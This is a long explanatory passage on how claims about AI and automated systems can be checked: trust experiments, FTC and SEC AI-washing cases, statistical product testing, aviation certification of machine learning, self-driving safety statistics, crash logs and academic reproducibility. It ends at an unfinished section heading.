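In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 Americans to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their minds. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and told the others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions.

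Participants told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it noticeably more often than the rest. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. The advertised figure still mattered after that, but much less. It explained 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from 6.1%. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

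In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After the perfect run, people still followed a model more if they had read that it was 90% accurate rather than 60%. After the poor run, the stated figure had no detectable effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared claims of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap had an effect even after people had seen the model get only 55% right.

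Twenty cases are weak evidence of a product's accuracy. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so participants who saw that score had good reason to still give some weight to an advertised figure from a test on a larger sample. But a model that is 90% accurate would score 11 or lower less than once in 10,000 tries, so participants who saw a score of 11 were right to discount the claim.

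In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted the model more when given any accuracy figure, even 50%. The 50% claim had almost no effect when the researchers also explained it as a frequency. Buyers could likewise ask vendors how many cases in every hundred the product gets wrong.

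Vendors sometimes offer explanations of a model's answers as a reason to trust it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that accuracy affected users' trust more than how faithfully the explanations described the model. This is reassuring, because a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

All these experiments used simple tasks with little at stake. Yin and colleagues warn that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might behave differently. A doctor may also see the results of a mistake only weeks later, if at all, and until then must rely mainly on the advertised figure.

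### Evidence before advertising

American law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. A company that advertises a guess of "98 percent" and later finds a study to support the number has still broken the rule. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The order against Workado applies this rule to the company's future advertising. Workado may make claims about how well its product works only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for four years. The FTC's announced terms include no fine or refunds, though each later violation could cost up to $53,088. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's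 note to clients, says that the standards for such evidence about AI products are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

The rule covers factual claims. A company accused of exaggerating can reply that its words were puffery, meaning praise too vague for any reasonable customer to treat as fact. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan was puffery by itself but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced customers. By the same logic, "our smartest model yet" is probably safe on a billboard but riskier above a table of benchmark scores.

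Unfortunately, this defence means a company that publishes a precise error rate takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. For a buyer, the precise claim is the better sign, because critics can try to disprove it.

### AI washing and investors

AI washing means overstating to customers or investors how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, brought its first cases of this kind in March 2024. One was against Delphia, an investment adviser that had told clients its AI used their personal data to help choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such system. The firm paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

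Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million after telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that the app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically and that contract workers placed the orders by hand.

To prove securities fraud, the authorities generally have to show that someone knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important to their decision. Nate's level of automation was clearly important to investors, because an app that needs a worker for every order costs much more to expand. But a shopper whose shoes arrived had no reason to suspect anything. Even if the app passed every test of whether it completed purchases, the company could still be defrauding its investors.

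Businesses that buy AI services can be deceived too. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over "Active Listening", a marketing service supposedly powered by AI. It alleged that the firms had falsely told customers they offered the service, and they agreed to pay $930,000 in total. *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this consisted of an escrowed payment of $880,000 and two payments of $25,000.

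More cases against AI companies may follow. The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. But the SEC is bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September (SEC, 2026), which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline, though it also says that the agency's leaders want staff to do more.

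### What enforcement can't tell a user

Regulators look at very few products. If the FTC has never sued a vendor, the vendor's claims may be true, or nobody may have checked them. Even after a successful case, customers may not know whether the product works. Delphia's clients learned that the advertised AI didn't exist, but not whether their investments were any good. A settlement also describes the product as it was when the company advertised it, and the company may have released several new models since.

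The authorities' priorities can also differ from users'. PYMNTS's *SEC's AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) connects the SEC's new interest in AI disclosures with worries about infrastructure spending and circular financing. These issues matter to shareholders, but knowing how a company paid for its data centres doesn't help a hospital choose an alarm. Statutes aimed at frontier developers deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

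In July 2026 the FTC made a more disputed proposal, a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. The group wants the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers. Customers have an interest in knowing when a vendor has changed a model's answers, but deciding which answer to a political question is undistorted is much harder than establishing that a detector is right 53% of the time.

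### Testing the product on 100 of your own cases

A buyer can learn more from a few days of testing a product on past work than from most advertisements. Suppose a vendor says its program misreads 1% of invoices. The buyer picks 100 of last month's invoices at random, decides what will count as an error, and has staff record the right answers without seeing the program's. The program misreads five of them, whereas a 1% error rate would produce one on average.

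The measured error rate is 5%, but another 100 invoices might give a different number. The simple formula for a 95% margin gives

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 5% ± 4.3 percentage points

or 0.7% to 9.3%. That range includes the advertised 1%, but the formula is unreliable when errors are rare. A better method, called the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, finds the true error rates that could plausibly have produced this result. At its lower limit, five or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. At its upper limit, five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For five errors in 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which excludes 1%.

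The buyer can also check the vendor's number directly. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of five or more errors would be

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.3%

So the program almost certainly misreads more than 1% of this buyer's invoices. The vendor may still have told the truth about its own test, perhaps because it used cleaner scans, much as Epic's first figures were right under Epic's definition. Either way, a buyer who processes 10,000 invoices a month should plan for somewhere between 160 and 1,130 errors instead of the advertised 100, and should check how much the five mistakes would have cost.

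A test of 100 cases is better at exposing a bad product than at confirming a good one. If the product makes no errors, the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 cases without an error. A bad product can also pass a small test. If the buyer rejects any product that makes four or more errors in 100 cases, one with a true error rate of 5% will still pass about a quarter of the time. If the buyer instead runs 300 cases and allows up to seven errors, that product will pass less than 2% of the time. A product with a true error rate of 1% will fail this larger test only about 1% of the time.

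The contract should require the vendor to identify the model version and give notice before changing it, so that the buyer can run the same cases again. Suppose the new version fixes two old errors but introduces six new ones, raising the total from five to nine. If each of the eight changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time, so the buyer should try more cases before complaining. Some should be new, because the vendor's system has already processed the old ones and the vendor may have used them to improve it.

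## What evidence do aviation and road-safety regulators need?

Safety regulators have to judge whether a system will cause accidents so rare that no test of reasonable length is likely to produce one. A buyer can test a product on 100 invoices because misread invoices are fairly common and cost little. Aviation regulators ask for evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so road-safety regulators learn about many faults only after crashes. AI that learns its behaviour from data makes both regulators' work harder. It breaks the chain of documents that supports an aircraft's certificate, and it leaves crash investigators relying on records that the manufacturer designed and holds.

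### From hazards to failure targets

Certification of an aircraft system starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its worst likely effect. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner is classed as catastrophic. It must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single fault must not be able to cause it.

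The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each one's share is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Manufacturers usually meet such a target with redundancy. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if even 1% of failures hit both sensors at once, for example because of ice, both will fail once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. Software is the extreme case because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input.

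### The rule of three

Testing can't get anywhere near one in a billion. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one failure per billion hours. That would take 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The test flights would also have to resemble real service, and a software change could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

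| Worst effect of the failure | Target per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

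The targets are for large passenger aircraft. A fifth level, E, covers functions with no effect on safety. Testing alone is a realistic way to check a level C function, because 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would collect enough hours in one year. At levels A and B, regulators need another kind of evidence.

### What DO-178C asks for

For software, that other evidence is mostly about how the manufacturer wrote and checked the program. DO-178C, the industry standard that regulators accept for airborne software, sets objectives to meet rather than a required failure rate. The number of objectives rises with the danger a failure would pose, from 26 at level D to 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work.

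Most of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose an aircraft must not allow reverse thrust in flight. Engineers turn this rule into a software requirement, then into more detailed requirements, then into code, and they write tests for each requirement. A reviewer can trace the rule to the lines of code that enforce it, or trace any line back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended, so the engineers have to justify or remove it.

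Level A also requires thorough testing of every decision in the code. For example, if the program permits reverse thrust when the wheels are on the ground and either of two altimeters reads close to zero, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

Nobody has proved that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers and regulators accept the connection because of long experience, and airliners' safety record is good evidence for it. But nearly all of that experience is with software that people wrote line by line.

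### Why learned behaviour doesn't fit

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. The committee concluded that they left a gap. The main reasons, according to its slides for a meeting with regulators (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), are that people can't directly understand the design of a trained model and can't trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

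The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the same problem in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. Designers normally derive each detailed requirement from the one above it, but with a learned system "those links are broken". The most detailed requirements are the trained network itself, perhaps thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and no engineer can say which weight serves which requirement.

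An engineer designing a camera system to find runways can write "detect the runway from three miles away" but can't break this down into rules about pixels, which is why the system uses machine learning. Conventional test coverage doesn't help much. A neural network's program is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so one photograph can run nearly every line of it, and tests can reach full line coverage even if the system misses every runway in fog.

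The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways such a system can misbehave, which also undermines the hazard analysis. It considers the regulations adequate for systems that stop learning before they enter service, because the rules require only that equipment does its job and that failures are acceptably rare or harmless. However, there is no accepted way to show that these systems meet those requirements.

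### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out the most detailed replacement for the missing links. In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA proposes "learning assurance", meaning planned work to show that a manufacturer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements, copes with new data and stays reliable in all foreseeable conditions. Traditional methods still cover the aircraft and the rest of its software. For a camera that finds runways, the additional steps would run roughly as follows:

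1. Engineers define the conditions in which the camera must work, such as distance, light, rain, runway markings and blur from vibration, including how these depend on one another.
2. They set requirements for the data, covering its accuracy, origin, labels, completeness and resemblance to real flights.
3. They collect and label the images, and divide them into separate sets for training the model, for tuning it and for the final test.
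4. They train the model, and check how well it performs on new images and how much small changes to an image alter its answer.
5. They convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and check it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
6. They test it within the whole system, then monitor it in service in case conditions drift away from the training data.

Data requirements therefore serve some of the purpose that detailed software requirements used to serve. A reviewer can ask why the training set contains no pictures of snow, even though they can't ask why a weight has the value 0.37. Training and test data need to be separate to prevent contamination, as with a benchmark. If pictures from one landing appear in both, the model may pass by recognising the airport.

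Completeness is the hardest of these requirements to meet. If ten conditions each have five possible ranges, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and a million images can cover at most about a tenth of them. Engineers have to argue that the model will behave sensibly in the rest. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to show compliance. They studied data completeness, model robustness and how well models perform on new cases.

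EASA doesn't think the methods are ready for the most dangerous functions. In the March 2024 paper, it planned to reject machine-learning components at levels A and B at first. It would accept models trained without labelled examples only at level D. These limits fit the evidence that manufacturers can currently provide. At level C, a manufacturer could support its learning assurance with a meaningful amount of failure-free operation, but at level A it would be relying on methods with little track record.

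The agency also classifies systems by how much they do on their own. Level 1 systems assist a person, who takes every action. Level 2 systems can act automatically, but a person oversees them and can override them at any time. Level 3 systems have full authority, and a person monitors them remotely or not at all. The level does not indicate how dangerous a failure would be, since advice alone can cause an accident if it is wrong and the pilot follows it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

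### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has been less prescriptive. It plans to gain experience with small drones, experimental aircraft and low-risk functions, and to agree with the manufacturer on the evidence for each project in an "issue paper". Once it has agreed on similar evidence for several projects, it can turn that into general guidance. This avoids fixing rules for a technology that may soon change, but a company starting a project can't tell how much evidence will be enough.

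The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which the developer trains and then freezes, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A regulator can check each version of a frozen system before it flies. If a system changes during flight, the regulator would have to approve the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research question. In 2024, the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

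The FAA is exploring assurance cases, built on three properties, for systems that nobody can trace line by line. The developer must have understood what the system should do (intent), the system must do it (correctness), and it must not do anything else that is dangerous (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI because the developer may not know what unexpected behaviour to look for.

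One way around this is to pair the network with a simple, conventional backup that monitors the network's output and takes over when it leaves safe limits. The FAA reasonably asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it isn't used all the time. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, a backup that always climbs away from the runway is safe but can never land the plane. The manufacturer must then show that the backup detects problems early enough.

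The FAA also tells its staff and manufacturers not to describe AI as a copilot or a colleague, and it avoids talking about trust in AI. It does so because a person or a company has to be responsible for the system. A pilot who expects software to fail the way a human does may also misjudge it.

### The industry standard, and what regulators have approved

Regulators would like to point manufacturers to an industry standard, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing one for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than level C and leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. It hoped to publish in June 2026 but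 missed that date. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The committee's 2025 draft standard doesn't quite match EASA's limits. It would allow machine learning in air traffic software at the second-highest of the four software levels, which EASA's 2024 paper ruled out. A supplier could therefore follow the standard and still not get European approval, unless the committee or EASA changes its position.

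| Document | Scope | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | General standards for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; EASA had not yet responded in September |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Adds advanced automation and AI that learns by trial and error | Draft; comments closed in August |
| FAA's roadmap | Principles, research and plans for guidance | In place since 2024, with no date for formal advisory circulars |
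| ARP6983/ED-324 | Frozen models trained on labelled data, up to level C | Draft, due on 31 December |

EASA explains in its consultation notice that the European rules respond to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released the third issue of the concept paper, which covers operations further in the future, with nobody present.

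Manufacturers aren't waiting for all this. The FAA wrote in 2024 that many applications using machine learning were under review, without naming them. EASA has tested its guidance on a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and on an automatic taxiing system with Boeing, but these exercises didn't certify either system. A medal from EASA's first "AI Olympics" in September 2026, where conference attendees voted on ten finalists, is even further from certification. One finalist, a cockpit program called FOR-DEC AI, helps crews compare their options and leaves the decision to the pilot.

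ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, is the closest to an established system. The FAA describes the ACAS X standards as replacing hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. In service, though, ACAS X looks up its advice in a fixed table that engineers can examine, so it is much easier to assess than a neural network that reads camera images.

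Regulators also use AI. In October 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the risks of a new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so an outside review would provide an independent check that its own assessment can't. The request doesn't show that the tool is unsafe.

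### Proving things about small networks

Mathematical proof can sometimes supply evidence that testing can't. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Its table of advice took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each one takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

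In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method for proving statements about such networks. Each network has 300 internal units. A unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it has two possible states. For any one combination of states, the network is a linear formula. Checking every combination would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary for the proof.

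Katz and colleagues could then prove, for example, that the relevant networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, including ones no tester would think of. They also found an input for which one network broke a rule about when to continue a gentle turn. Both results are much more useful to a regulator than another thousand successful test flights.

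But a proof about one piece of advice doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other, which depends on a series of advice, the drone's response and what the other pilot does. The sensors may report the wrong distance. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. And the rules have to be right, which is the same difficulty mathematicians had with formal statements of the Navier–Stokes problem.

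Newer tools can handle much larger networks. The greater obstacle for a runway camera is that nobody has a formula for which images contain a runway, so engineers can only prove things about one picture at a time. ACAS Xu was a good candidate for proof because its inputs were five meaningful numbers and engineers already had a table to compare it with.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with an elaborate process for checking claims can still check the wrong one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and it did what its requirements specified.

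Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed signals from two different kinds of sensor. During flight testing Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees based on a signal from one sensor. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still used 0.6 degrees, and that it didn't account for MCAS starting again each time the pilots corrected it.

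Boeing's hazard analysis also classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The pilots of the two aircraft faced several alarms at once, and those on the first flight had never been told that MCAS existed.

In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. The group was relying on an old description, so it believed MCAS operated only in high-speed manoeuvres and left it out of its training report. Other parts of Boeing and the FAA knew that this had changed.

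The same thing could easily happen with a learned system, which a company may retrain many times during development. The regulator should therefore see a list of changes and the new model's results on the old tests, and treat any increase in the system's authority as a reason to redo the hazard analysis. With these requirements, the regulator would have caught the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

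After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and later did the same for the 787. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the agency restored this authority in July 2026 after an eight-month review of production and quality systems. Each certificate covers one aircraft as it leaves the factory. The inspection can catch a badly fitted part, but a MAX that matched the original design would still have had the dangerous version of MCAS.

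### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Nobody has a list of requirements for driving as complete as an airliner's, so companies that develop self-driving cars often point to their miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles they would need. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

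−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. For 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that a car was safe before it went on sale. They were right about deaths, but a fleet in service collects miles much faster than 100 test cars. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would have about 1.4 deaths on average over that distance and a 25% chance of none, so regulators could have learned little about Waymo's death rate even from a record of no deaths.

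Injuries are much more common than deaths, so regulators can detect a difference in injury rates sooner. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the size of the reduction was very uncertain, but it was unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo's own figures for the first 127 million miles show a reduction of about 90%.

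These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than typical human drivers would have in the places where they operated. The figures don't show how the cars would do in a snowy town where they had never driven, and they combine results from many versions of the software. Outsiders can count Waymo's crashes in federal reports but largely depend on the company for the number of miles driven.

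### Safer than whom?

The choice of human drivers for comparison can change the result considerably, but in one study it made less difference than chance could have. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have been expected to cause 26 injury claims, and Waymo's cars caused two, a reduction of 92%. Compared only with newer cars, many of which have features such as automatic braking, the reduction was 90%. With only two claims, the true reduction in the first comparison could be anywhere between about 72% and 99%, if the figure for humans is exactly right.

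Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas without Autopilot and about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. On these figures, Autopilot looks nine times as safe as the average driver and six times as safe as a Tesla driver without it.

But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose everyone has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and the software makes no difference. If drivers with Autopilot do 90% of their miles on highways, they will have 0.65 crashes per million miles. If the average driver does 30% of their miles on highways, the average will be 1.55. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. When the transport researcher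 Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

Tesla's other comparisons have similar problems. Tesla counts crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or other restraint, but takes the national average from government statistics that count crashes differently. Its cars are also newer than average. And a person is supposed to supervise Autopilot, so the crash rate describes the driver and the software together. If drivers prevent 99 of every 100 accidents the software would cause, the published rate won't show how often the software would crash without them, which a regulator would need to know before allowing the car to drive itself.

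None of this shows that Autopilot is dangerous. Tesla could answer most of the objections by publishing crash counts and mileage by road type, speed and software version, alongside the same figures for its cars with Autopilot off. Waymo's comparison is more convincing because it covers similar roads and Waymo's cars have no driver to take over.

### Crash reports

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla's own statistics use a five-second window. Both windows include crashes where the system hands control back just before impact, but the longer one will also include crashes that the driver caused unaided.

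NHTSA warns against using its crash totals to rank companies. The reports don't include miles driven, and a company whose cars send back data automatically will hear about more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. A company could therefore look worse because its fleet is bigger or its records are better. Companies also have to report milder crashes for driverless cars than for cars with driver assistance. The published reports vary in detail too. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so the public often can't tell whether a Tesla was stationary when another car hit it.

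Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In autumn 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped buses at least 19 times. The district had video from the buses. Waymo's low injury rate was genuine, but it did not reveal this fault. The company recalled its software in December to correct it.

### Reconstructing an accident

One of the questions in the 2020 report on verifiable claims was whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to an autonomous vehicle's accident. Investigators had already done this once, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's logs showed that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label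 changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

An ordinary car's event data recorder could not have shown any of this. These devices store data such as speed and braking, traditionally for the last five seconds before a crash at two readings a second. A federal rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The longer record will help to show what the car did, but to find out why, investigators also need to know what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and which version was running. United Nations rules for some automated cars require a separate record of when the system was active and when it asked the driver to take over, so investigators can at least tell whether the system or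 the driver was supposed to be driving.

A detailed log is useful only if the regulator sees it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

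After an airliner crash, government investigators take the flight recorders and can read the data without relying on the airline's account. A driverless car's most useful logs usually sit on the company's own servers, in a format the company's engineers designed. To get comparable evidence, a regulator has to specify what the cars must record, and secure the right to read those records, before the cars go into service.

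## Can academics check what companies publish?

Academics can check much of what AI companies publish, but they have more success checking results than methods. They can test a model on new questions, or examine a chip layout or a predicted crystal. They can rarely repeat the work that produced these results, because companies withhold the data, the code or the model, and academics have no power to demand them.

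### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a company reports that its model answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly. A researcher could rerun the company's test and see whether she gets the same score. She could repeat the experiment with her own code and new questions of the same kind. Or she could test whether the conclusion holds in other settings, for example with questions from patients in another country.

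| Check | What the researcher needs | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | The code, questions and prompts, and the same model version | The company made a mistake or left out a detail |
| Repeating the experiment | A full description of the method, similar data and enough computing power | The first result was lucky, or depended on one laboratory's set-up |
| Testing elsewhere | New data and access to the model | The claim is true, but narrower than it sounded |

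If the claim is about how the company trained the model, the researcher also needs the training code and data, and enough computing power to train another model.

Rerunning the code is usually the easiest check but also the weakest, since a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer twice. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

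Academics can't even rerun an experiment if the model no longer exists. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early code-writing model that about 100 academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers who applied. If a company releases a model's weights, researchers can keep their own copy indefinitely.

### What companies withhold

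*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of what companies disclose. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by about ten points on average.

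The average final score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made several stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

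The total score is of limited use to someone who wants to check a result, because disclosing water use earns as many points as publishing test code. A few of the indicators are much more relevant:

| What the company discloses or provides | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Downloadable weights | 5 |
| A scheme that gives researchers free use of the model | 5 |
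| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
| Computing power used for the final training run | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company published scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders what they needed to rerun the tests, and no company gave them a way to rule out contamination. These findings cover the companies' main models in spring 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

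### Google's chip layouts

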